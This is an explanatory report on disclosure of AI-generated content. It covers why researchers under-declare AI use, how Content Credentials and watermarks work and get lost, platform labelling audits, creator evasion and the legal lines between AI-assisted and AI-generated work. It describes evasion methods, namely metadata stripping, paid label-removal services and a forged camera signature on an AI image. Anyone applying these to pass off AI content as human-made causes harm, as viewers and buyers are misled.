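Avi Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI responsibly, thinks fear is the main reason researchers don't declare their AI use. In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, he argues that a paper has to get past several editors and reviewers, and that one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. His editing company gets a growing number of requests to "de-AI" texts, or remove the signs that AI wrote or translated them. These customers presumably know that they used AI, but they may not be typical, since people with nothing to hide have no reason to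 ask.

Authors also have some reason to worry about the label penalty. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated research abstracts lowest for quality and trust when a label attributed them entirely to AI. Abstracts that people had written and AI had edited were rated highest for clarity. An author who anticipates these reactions will therefore disclose editing and not mention any greater use of AI, which is roughly the pattern in the disclosures at ICLR.

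It's less clear that editors punish disclosure. At the JAMA Network, manuscripts with an AI declaration were less likely to be sent for review, but so were AACR manuscripts that the detector flagged. The AACR's editors probably never saw the detector's scores, which came from a later analysis. Papers written with AI may be weaker on average, or editors may dislike the style whether or not authors disclose using AI.

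AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between disclosure and a journal's acceptance rate or impact factor. If fear alone kept authors from disclosing AI use, they might disclose less at the most selective journals, where a small disadvantage could matter more. The finding is only weak evidence against that explanation, because AI use itself could differ between journals.

The rules on disclosure may confuse writers. Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure if AI helped to "create, review, revise, or edit" the text, but not if it only checked the grammar. An author who accepts 40 suggestions from a writing assistant could reasonably call that either editing or grammar checking. Of the 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked, only 35 had any guidelines on disclosure. The policies of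 the field's four main societies didn't specify what details a disclosure statement should contain.

Authors fill such gaps with their own rules. One researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use when he could have done the task himself. Others may not realise that they used AI, because companies have built it into word processors and search engines. Perlis and his co-authors, replying to a letter in *Author AI Disclosure*, also suggest that authors disagree about which uses they need to disclose.

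In Eurosurveillance, 57 authors declared that they had used AI but left out the version. This is an unusually clear example of confusion or carelessness, because they had already made the embarrassing admission that they used AI and had little to gain by hiding which version of ChatGPT it was.

But nearly all the disclosures are about editing, which counts against confusion as the main explanation. If authors were mainly unsure which uses they had to declare, they would be most likely to leave out light editing and declare the substantial uses that clearly count. Substantial uses may be rare, though, so this doesn't prove that authors are hiding them.

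The wording of the question also matters. The JAMA Network asks whether the author used AI to create or edit the manuscript. Someone who ran a spellchecker might honestly answer no, but it's hard to see how someone who had ChatGPT rewrite the abstract could. Where a form asks this plainly, self-interest probably explains more of the missing disclosures than confusion does. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes Alex Glynn, a research literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, who compares undisclosed AI use to an undisclosed conflict of interest and calls it "a lie".

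Authors also know that journals seldom check. When the AACR banned reviewers from using AI in late 2023, the number of flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter and then started rising again. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, did check submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which restricts AI use. It ran Pangram on them, decided to reject 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, and asked for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123. At the false positive rate that Evanko and Di Natale measured, only about two of the track's roughly 970 papers would be flagged by mistake. A mistaken flag is still serious for the authors concerned, and Staiman opposes such screening because he considers detectors unreliable.

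The preprint of the BMJ study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, concludes that compulsory questions "may have only limited value" without other measures, including help with detecting undisclosed use. The JAMA Network is trying to make its rules clearer. In August 2026 it published new guidance on when and how to disclose particular uses, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). If confusion has been the main obstacle to disclosure, the rate there should now rise well above the 6% it reached in late 2025, and faster than at journals that kept their old wording.

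## Do provenance marks survive on the way to the viewer?

Authors who declare their own AI use can choose what to disclose. An embedded mark doesn't depend on their choice, because the camera or AI tool writes it into the file automatically. But viewers benefit only if the mark lasts until the file reaches a platform, and the platform finds it and shows a label.

### What does a Content Credential prove?

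A Content Credential is a signed record of a file's history. C2PA, the industry coalition that maintains the standard, describes a process that comes down to four steps:

1. A camera, an editing program or an AI tool records statements about the file, such as when it originated, which tools changed it and whether AI generated it.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds this to the record. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
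3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. The signature identifies the product, or the company behind it, and not necessarily the person who made the picture.
4. Anyone with a compatible program can then check the signature, recalculate the hash and see whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

If the file passes the checks, the viewer knows who signed the record and that nobody has altered the record or the picture since. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, and the signature doesn't prove that the record's statements are true. If a camera's clock is wrong, for example, its photographs will carry the wrong date and still pass every check. A signed photograph can also show a staged scene. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard and describes what it offers as "provenance signals, not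 proof of authenticity".

A missing credential proves even less, because using the standard is optional and most ways of uploading a file remove the record, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. C2PA begins with "Maybe" when it answers whether people should distrust media without credentials.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive processing that discards metadata. But it holds much less information. A watermark may show that OpenAI's tools produced an image, while a Content Credential can also list later edits. OpenAI has put credentials in its images since 2024 and began adding Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

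If a file loses its credential, a watermark can lead a checking program to a copy of the credential stored online. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that linking watermarks and credentials in this way makes high-confidence checks possible for many more files.

Reading a watermark requires the right detector, which the company behind the watermark may not share. In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven companies didn't appear to have one, although new laws in California and the EU call for such tools. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images from the company's own generator.

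Even a good detector can't rule out that AI was used to make an image. When OpenAI's public checker finds no mark, its result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost its marks or come from another company's model.

### Where can the label disappear?

If someone uses an AI tool to make a realistic picture of a flooded street and posts it without mentioning AI, the picture may carry no provenance mark because the tool never added one. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes marking as limited but growing, and most common for images. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators.

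Even a company that marks its output may not mark all of it. In October 2025, OpenAI added Content Credentials to videos from its Sora app, but not to videos from the version for software developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, the makers of many smaller image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards.

A platform may discard a file's provenance credentials during upload. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters confirmed that a Sora video carried credentials naming OpenAI, then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to click to open. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

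A platform can still label a picture after discarding its credential, as long as it reads the credential first. But if a viewer downloads the picture of the flooded street and shares it on another platform, the second platform receives a file with no credential, even though nobody has tried to hide anything.

The platform may also look for the mark in the wrong place. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, explained why labels were missing from an Indicator test in March 2026. Meta AI wrote its AI disclosure in ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put theirs in Content Credentials, but used different versions of that standard.

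| Maker of the image | Labelled by Instagram? | Labelled by LinkedIn? | Labelled by Pinterest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Some images | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Apparently not | Yes | No |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the marks of two of the three companies, which probably explains why each labelled 67% of the test files. A file made with Meta AI would have got a label on Pinterest but not on LinkedIn.

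Finally, the platform may detect the mark but not show it to viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data, but sometimes only for internal purposes. Other platforms put the label where few people will see it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that only 60% of AI labels on Instagram and 82% on YouTube were visible without opening the description, compared with all of them on TikTok and X.

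Even when platforms display a label, viewers rarely interact with it. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed "AI info" labels more than a trillion times, and users clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025). These figures are probably the source of the 0.006% that Wessel cites, which is a share of views, not of users. People can read a label without clicking on it.

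These losses compound. If 80% of AI images had a mark, 80% of those marks survived until the platform checked for them, the platform recognised 80% of the surviving marks, and it displayed a label for 80% of the marks it recognised, only about 41% of AI images would reach viewers with a label.

### How many labels reach viewers?

Four tests have measured this with AI files of known origin.

| Date | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled | Source |
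|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) | Indicator |
| October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One post, in its description | The Washington Post |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) | Indicator |
| September 2026 | 17 images and videos, making 59 uploads to four platforms | 36 uploads (61%): Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 | Rijsbosch and colleagues |

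The last test took place seven weeks after the EU's labelling rules took effect, and its results were better than those of the earlier tests. Instagram improved the most, from 14% in March to 82% in September. But Indicator used tools from only three companies in March, while Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The September test was also small and used a single new account on each platform.

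Missing marks explain few of the labelling failures in September. Only the two files from the generator Luma had no machine-readable mark. The platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads of other files, or 65%. The remaining 18 had a mark and still received no label.

Results also varied by generator. All seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini got a label, but only one of the seven from Kling AI did. Instagram and X labelled everything from OpenAI, while TikTok and YouTube labelled none of it. TikTok's result is surprising because it says it reads Content Credentials, which the OpenAI files had, and in July it announced that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). YouTube had recognised all of OpenAI's test files in March. Its September result rests on a single video and may be a fluke,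 but evidently a platform can miss marks that it detected before.

When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original metadata was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers detect had survived. A platform that searched for these watermarks could therefore label many files that arrive without credentials. TikTok also wrote its own AI label into the files people downloaded, which should help the next platform.

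Test uploads may make platforms look better than they are, because the files come straight from the generator, whereas real posts have often passed through editing apps or other platforms first. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 real posts in late August 2026 and examined 500 closely, 400 of which came from searches on subjects such as war, floods and politics. They identified 43 deepfakes among those 400, and only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%.

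The researchers may also have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that they had judged to be real or unclear turned out to have an AI label, so a platform with access to the original file sometimes identified AI content that three experts looking at the picture did not. Nobody knows how many equally convincing fakes had no label.

Posts found through AI-related searches, such as "madewithai", had labels more often. People who advertise their use of AI have little reason to avoid a label, so labels are probably least common among people who want the picture to pass for real. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

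Platforms now do more of the labelling themselves. In August 2025, an audit of automated AI accounts on TikTok found that the accounts had labelled 30% of their posts and TikTok only 1%. A year later, creators had added only about 40% of the labels in the Instagram and TikTok posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected. Labels were also much more common on YouTube videos uploaded after June 2026, perhaps because YouTube had introduced its own detection system in May. By November, X was testing automatic tags too (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

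### Is this gaming?

The testers who uploaded the content weren't trying to hide anything, so the labels were missing because a company somewhere between the generator and the feed had failed to write, read or display the mark. In October 2025, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools.

The labelling errors in March 2026 look more like neglect than an attempt to protect engagement. They depended on the file format rather than the value of the post. A company trying to protect engagement would have no reason to label OpenAI's pictures and skip Google's, as Pinterest did, or to treat Meta's pictures in the opposite way from its rivals. Platforms do have a motive to leave labels off, because labelled posts tend to get fewer likes, and in the platform model by Wu and colleagues, a platform sometimes earns more by tolerating concealment.

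A platform's neglect of labelling can still be deliberate. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute Indicator's first results and said that labelling would improve with time. Five months later, Instagram was the only platform in the test that had not improved. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, said in Indicator's second audit that platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they had the will.

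Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes technology companies, accepts that there may be real technical obstacles but wants companies to say what they are. Incompatible versions of a standard are one. However, Instagram's jump between March and September suggests that Meta could fix much of the problem within months. The EU and Californian rules came into force between those dates, which may have made fixing it a higher priority.

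Toolmakers face similar incentives. A company that marks its images bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to people who see the images elsewhere. In March 2026, Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its meta.ai site, even though it sat on C2PA's steering committee. This is a failure to provide a public good, which can happen without any intent to deceive.

Motives are harder to judge in advertising, where the advertiser wants sales and the platform wants the advertiser's money. In a study of Facebook and Instagram adverts from 509 brands, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged about one file in 11 as containing AI media and found a disclosure on only two of those files (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*).

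A detector company benefits from a result like this, but its software's errors can't fully explain the result. If the detector caught every AI file and also wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about half of its flags would be wrong, but still only around one in 800 of the real AI files would have a disclosure. The study can't establish who was at fault. The brands may not have disclosed their use of AI, or Meta may have failed to act on marks in the files.

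A platform's neglect also makes it easier for uploaders to deceive viewers. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa with the words "Live now". The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but Meta's systems did not send it to a human reviewer. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, explains in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that Meta could then label only still images automatically. For video, it relied on users to disclose AI use.

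The people behind the page were unlikely to do so, because they were misrepresenting themselves as journalists and the page was eligible to earn money from its viewers. After the Board took up the case, Meta decided too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board disagreed and ruled that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label. It also urged Meta to attach credentials and watermarks to the output of its own AI tools, and to display credentials whenever they are available.

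### What if the mark is misleading?

A mark can reach the viewer and still mislead. When Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs in 2024, the metadata was often accurate, because the photographer had used a generative editing tool. Meta wrongly turned a record of one edit into a claim about the whole picture. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that PetaPixel, a photography news site, found in tests that changing a "tiny speck" with Adobe's tool was enough to trigger the tag.

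Meta chose the vaguer name "AI info" to cover both edited and generated pictures, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. Meta has since moved the label from the post into a menu that viewers have to open, if the file's marks indicate that AI modified the content.

This spares photographers who remove a speck of dust, but it also lowers coverage. A photograph with a burning building added by AI seems to get the same treatment, though most viewers would want to know that the fire was added. To treat the two differently, Meta would need to know how much the edit changed, and a statement that AI modified the file doesn't include that.

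People whose work is wrongly labeled as AI-generated often have little recourse. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a way to appeal such labels. YouTube now lets creators remove a label that came from its own detection system, but not one based on more reliable signals.

Credentials can also help photographers prove that a picture came from a camera. Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023. In principle, the feature gives photographers an easy way to prove that they did not use AI, which most creators lack and the unravelling argument requires. If most honest photographers could show such proof, viewers would have good reason to doubt realistic pictures without it. For now, platforms usually remove the proof before viewers see the picture.

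The proof of provenance also has to be reliable. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025 and confirmed a flaw within about a week. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the problem, later got his camera to add a genuine signature to an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, falsely marking the image as a photograph.

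Nikon suspended the service and cancelled every certificate it had issued for the feature. Honest owners could then no longer use the credentials on their real photographs as proof. But the pug picture could still pass, because the available checking tools did not look for cancelled certificates by default. When Horshack made a tool look for them, it rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

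Many cameras work offline, and Microsoft concludes that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance. It recommends protecting the signing process with secure hardware inside the device. Programs that check provenance also need to compare different kinds of evidence, because Nemecek and colleagues found that a file can carry both valid credentials implying human authorship and an AI watermark.

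## How do creators and buyers adapt once a platform enforces its label?

Instagram labelled few AI test files in March 2026 and most of them in September, so platforms can raise coverage when they try. Once a platform enforces its label, creators have to decide whether to comply or try to evade the check, and buyers have to decide what an unlabelled work is worth. *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied both responses on an online art platform that tightened its rules twice.

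### Two rule changes on an art platform

The platform that Du and colleagues studied first required creators to disclose AI use, then later began reading the metadata in uploaded files and tagging AI works itself. DeviantArt, an art site with more than 75 million users, announced a similar disclosure rule in June 2023, according to RightsTech's *DeviantArt's Decision to Label AI Images Creates a Vicious Debate* (2023).

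Evasion fell after the first change but rebounded after the second, even though the platform could now check. Unlabelled works also got more engagement and sales.

Du and colleagues presented this research at AMCIS 2026, an information systems conference, in a category for short papers on unfinished work. The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and it doesn't name the platform. No fuller version seems to have appeared by December 2026.

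Their method, regression discontinuity in time, looks for a sudden jump on the date of a rule change. In its simplest form, researchers fit the equation

*y* = *α* + *βt* + *τD* + *γtD*,

where *y* is the outcome, *t* is the time since the change (negative beforehand), and *D* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The terms with *t* allow for a different trend on each side of the date, and *τ* is the jump. Suppose the share of AI works without a label was falling by one percentage point a month and had reached 40% when the rule took effect. If it then dropped straight to 28%, *τ* would be −12 points, because the old trend can't explain so sudden a fall.

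Researchers usually apply regression discontinuity to cut-offs such as a pass mark, where they can compare many pupils just above the line with many just below it. Here they have only one date on one platform. If a company released a popular image generator in the same week, *τ* would also include the effect of that release. If the platform announced its disclosure rule in advance, some creators may have rushed to upload unlabelled work before the deadline, which would make the later fall look too large.

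Slow responses are even harder to attribute to a rule. Creators can tick a new box on the first day, but they need time to discover what an automatic check misses. If evasion rose again over several months, something else could have caused it, such as new image tools that add no metadata. The rebound is the more surprising result, but the evidence that the rule caused it is probably weaker than the evidence that the rule caused the initial fall.

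How serious the rebound is also depends on what counts as evasion. If evasion means failing to declare AI use, the rebound may include creators who stopped declaring because the platform now labelled their works automatically. The rebound is more serious if more AI works reached buyers unlabelled. Automatic tagging should have reduced that number by itself, so creators would have had to more than offset that reduction.

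### Why might a better check lead to more evasion?

Du and colleagues argue that automatic detection weakened deterrence by making enforcement less ambiguous. Under the first rule, creators who stayed silent could only guess how the platform might find out, perhaps through a moderator's suspicion or a customer's complaint. Once the platform relied on metadata, creators could work out which files it would catch. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that taking a screenshot can separate an image from its metadata, so creators could also beat the check that way.

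In the earlier inequality, the chance of discovery is now close to 100% for creators who leave the metadata in and close to zero for those who remove it, so the check mostly catches people who weren't trying hard to hide anything.

Evasion also becomes more profitable as coverage improves. In the opening example of 1,000 items, raising coverage from 30% to 90% cuts the AI share of unlabelled items from 23% to about 4%. If buyers know these shares and would pay 100 for a human-made item and 80 for an AI-made one, they should pay about 95 for an unlabelled item at 30% coverage and 99 at 90%. An AI-made item that escapes the label would then earn about 19 more than a labelled one, up from 15.

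A creator who stays silent about using AI and knows how to remove the metadata escapes detection nearly every time, and so gains almost the full 19. If the platform instead caught nine in ten AI-made items at random, a silent creator would gain 19 only one time in ten, or about 2 on average, which would hardly matter.

On Chinese shopping sites, sellers openly offer to remove AI labels for as little as $1.40. More elaborate services clean the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms.

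In theory, evasion should become less profitable as it spreads. If enough creators learned the trick to bring coverage down to 60%, AI would have made 15% of the unlabelled items, and well-informed buyers would pay less for them. But buyers can't easily see that share rising. On the art platform, evasion rebounded while unlabelled works were becoming more popular. Perhaps the automatic tags still removed more AI works from the unlabelled group than the new evasion added. If not, buyers trusted unlabelled works more while those works were becoming less likely to be human-made.

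### Do people trust unlabelled work more?

Du and colleagues infer from the extra engagement and sales that buyers had changed their beliefs. However, average sales of unlabelled works could rise even if no buyer had noticed the new policy. Suppose each human-made item in the example sells ten copies and each unlabelled AI-made item sells eight because it is less appealing. The 903 unlabelled items then sell 9.5 copies each on average. Once the platform labels another 180 AI-made items, the remaining 723 average 9.9 copies, a 4% rise, although no individual item sells any better. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the same human-made works before and after the change.

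Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide what to label. Wang and colleagues warned that AI labels might make people trust inaccurate content that has no label, because they assume a person wrote it. Warnings on disputed claims have a similar effect, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. When only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy, according to the literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

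AI labels on pictures can do the same. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports an experiment in which labelling AI images made people more likely to believe false claims that came with ordinary, unlabelled pictures. The participants seem to have treated "not AI" as a sign that the claim was true, but a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim, for example if it shows a different flood from the one in the caption. In the German experiment mentioned earlier, unlabelled images also came to seem slightly more authentic.

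But Altay and Gilardi, whose work the same paper discusses, found no such spillover when they labelled news headlines. One possible reason is that people care more about whether a photograph is real because they treat it as evidence that something happened, while a headline is only an assertion, whoever wrote it.

Labels might also make people more suspicious. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some of them to AI. This lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing, a result known as the Replicant Effect. When a platform starts tagging AI works, it reveals that it has such a mixture, so buyers could become warier of anything that looks artificial, tagged or not. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) says this already happens on Amazon, because readers can suspect any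 book and have no reliable way to check.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tend to attribute the works they like to humans, whatever their real source. An unlabeled AI picture is therefore less likely to arouse suspicion if it is appealing. The study didn't include purchases, so it doesn't measure how much a seller would gain from this.

### What have the music and video services done?

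Deezer, a French music streaming service, relies on software that detects AI music by the usually inaudible traces that generators leave in the audio. The company has tagged AI music for listeners since June 2025 and keeps tagged music out of recommendations and editorial playlists.

Deezer detected about 10,000 AI tracks a day in early 2025, or 10% of new uploads, according to We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026). The figure rose to 30,000 (28%) by June 2025 and 75,000 (44%) by spring 2026. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that it reached 90,000 in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

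These are tracks that the software caught. Deezer puts its miss rate at about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and its false positive rate at less than 1 in 10,000. At that miss rate, only about 180 AI tracks a day go untagged, and AI accounts for roughly 0.2% of the untagged uploads. But Deezer sells this software to other companies, and it can measure errors only on tracks whose origin it knows. The software may miss more tracks from unfamiliar generators and more recordings that mix AI with human performance. If it caught only 90% of AI tracks, another 10,000 a day would arrive untagged.

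Deezer's own figures allow a rough check on the growth of undetected AI tracks. The number of uploads its software didn't flag has stayed between about 77,000 and 95,000 a day. Thousands of those could be AI tracks, but their number can't be growing nearly as fast as the number of detected ones.

The tag doesn't seem to have discouraged uploaders, since detected AI tracks increased ninefold in about 18 months. Cheaper and better generators probably explain much of the growth. Another reason is that many uploaders don't need human listeners. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across Deezer's whole catalogue. Fraudsters play their own tracks automatically to collect royalties, so a label that puts off human listeners doesn't reduce their royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. In July 2026 it also announced that it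 would delete AI tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months.

Spotify's first AI labels relied on declarations. As of August 2025, it was taking no steps to label AI music (Michigan Public, 2025). Carman (2026) recounts in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that songs by an invented band, the Velvet Sundown, became popular that year, and that its creators distributed AI-generated photographs of the musicians. In September 2025, Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* announced a new spam filter and a system for disclosing AI use in song credits.

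These AI Credits are voluntary and reach Spotify through the artist's label or distributor. Spotify warns that a song without them may still involve AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits*. Apple Music's AI tags also rely on self-reporting, and Apple plans to make them compulsory.

In August 2026, Spotify announced a second label, the "AI Persona" badge, for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. It covers the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Artists can declare the status themselves, and Spotify's reviewers look for those who don't. The badge is much worse for an artist than a credit, because Spotify leaves artists with the badge out of its recommendations by default.

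Artists submit tens of thousands of AI Credits a day, and Spotify hopes they will be similarly honest about personas, but the incentives are worse. When reviewers identify an AI persona, they notify the artist, who can appeal or self-disclose. The announcement mentions no extra penalty for having waited. An artist who says nothing can therefore keep being recommended until reviewers identify the persona, and then be no worse off than one who disclosed it at the start. The main difference may be the wording of the label, since PPC Land reports that profiles identified by Spotify are labeled "Likely AI Persona".

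The rules are also fairly predictable, since Spotify is looking for photorealistic AI identities and starting with artists above a certain audience size. An uploader could use a cartoon as the profile picture or spread songs across many small profiles. Starting with popular artists is still sensible because it covers most of the profiles that listeners visit.

By October 2026 Spotify had put the badge on thousands of profiles and taken more than 50 million spam and low-quality tracks out of its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026). The 75 million in the headline is also the figure Spotify gave for removed spam in September 2025, not a count of hidden AI use. The company said it combines several signals, such as listening and upload patterns, because AI detection "has limitations". This mix is harder to game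 than the art platform's single metadata check.

Stereogum doesn't report how many of the badged artists had declared themselves. Tapping an artist's badge shows whether they did, so a researcher could count a sample. The count would overstate how many artists declared themselves unprompted, because some would have done so only after Spotify contacted them.

According to *Signals of Provenance* (2025), YouTube requires creators to declare realistic AI content and may add the label itself if they don't. Rijo dates this requirement to May 2025. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found 13 platforms that say they automatically label AI content that users fail to disclose or aren't required to disclose.

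| Label | Who decides | Main consequence | Reported scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI tag | Deezer's detector | No recommendations | 90,000 tracks a day | Deezer |
| Spotify's AI Credits | The artist | A line in the song credits | Tens of thousands a day | Spotify |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | The artist or Spotify's reviewers | No recommendations by default | Thousands of profiles | Stereogum |
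| YouTube's AI label | The creator or YouTube | A notice on the video | No figure | *Signals of Provenance* |

None of these figures is a count of undeclared uploads. YouTube could provide a useful one because, like the art platform, it first required creators to declare AI use and then added its own detection system a year later. If creators declared AI use less often after May 2026, that would suggest the rebound wasn't specific to one art site. YouTube would also need to check whether the undeclared videos still got an automatic label.

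### How do creators respond in China?

The Chinese enforcement totals given earlier are a poor measure of evasion, because they also cover other offences. jeffxiong's *The Label Mandate* cites a week in which seven platforms removed about 4,871 videos as evidence that the labelling rules have real force. The platforms seem to have removed those videos for their content, such as portrayals of revolutionary figures, rather than for missing labels.

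Enforcement also affects people who didn't use AI. In October 2025, the social media platform Xiaohongshu flagged a commissioned picture by an illustrator known as Shuixing as possibly containing AI. ChinaTalk's *Prove You're Human* reports that Shuixing responded by trying to redraw the picture without AI on a livestream, which was set up as a bet on whether the illustrator could do it. Such challenges have become a way to settle suspicions among artists who work on commission, and *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) examines them.

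A live redrawing is similar to the retests that exposed cheating in Chicago's schools. It can show whether an artist has the skill to make the picture, so it provides strong evidence against someone who can't draw at all. It is weaker evidence about a skilled artist, who could have used AI to save time on the original and still pass. Redrawing also takes hours of unpaid work, so an artist with many small commissions can't contest every mistaken tag this way.

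## How is the line between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" exploited?

A creator can admit to using AI and still avoid the worst label by choosing a milder one. In the Instagram experiments described earlier, the "AI-enhanced" label reduced engagement with an emotional post only about half as much as "AI-generated" did. A milder label is often hard to refute because laws, journals and shops draw the line in different places.

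### One article, five amounts of AI

Suppose a doctor is writing an article about air pollution and asthma for a news site or a medical journal. She might use AI only to check her spelling, or ask it for an outline and write every sentence herself. Or she might have AI write a draft, then edit it heavily, lightly or not at all.

| What AI does | Visible label in the EU? | Declaration to the JAMA Network? | What can she claim in a US copyright application? |
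|---|---|---|---|
| Checks spelling | No | No | The whole text |
| Suggests an outline | No | Unclear | The whole text |
| Writes a draft, which she edits heavily | Not if she also checked the facts | Yes | Her own changes |
| Writes a draft, which she edits lightly | Yes, if she only fixed the grammar | Yes | Little or nothing |
| Writes the final text | Yes, unless an editor checked and approved it | Yes | Nothing |

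The EU column follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't discuss outlines but treat spelling and minor polishing as "standard editing". The toolmaker must put a hidden mark in any article its system drafts, but the visible label depends on whether somebody checked the article, not on how much of it AI wrote. An untouched AI draft needs no label if an editor verifies every claim and the publisher takes responsibility for it, while the same draft needs one if the doctor spends a day improving its style without checking its facts.

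The voluntary code of practice doesn't change where this line falls, but firms that sign it must use the Commission's AI icon or an equivalent when a label is required, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

The JAMA Network asks whether AI was used to create or edit a manuscript, exempting basic spelling and grammar tools. An AI-generated outline is a borderline case, since it helped create the article but none of its words may appear there. An author would answer "yes" whether they rewrote an AI draft or submitted it unchanged, so an editor can't tell which happened from the answer alone.

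US copyright protects only what a person wrote. Under the US Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance, applicants must disclose AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that taking ideas from an AI outline doesn't affect an author's rights in her own writing, but that prompts alone don't make her the author of the output. Applicants therefore have a reason to exaggerate their share, because anyone may copy the parts they exclude. The Office mostly relies on what applicants tell it, although someone who knowingly misleads it can lose the benefits of registration.

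She could therefore truthfully tell the Copyright Office that AI wrote most of the article and still legally publish it in Europe without a label.

The Commission's examples also leave room for argument. It counts deleting a photograph's background as standard editing, but not removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning. A campaign team that deletes the empty seats behind a candidate has arguably done both. The Commission also lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no hidden mark, but it gives a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that doesn't need the visible label, which implies that an unreviewed one might.

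### How little review is enough?

Article 50(4) of the AI Act exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest from disclosure if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

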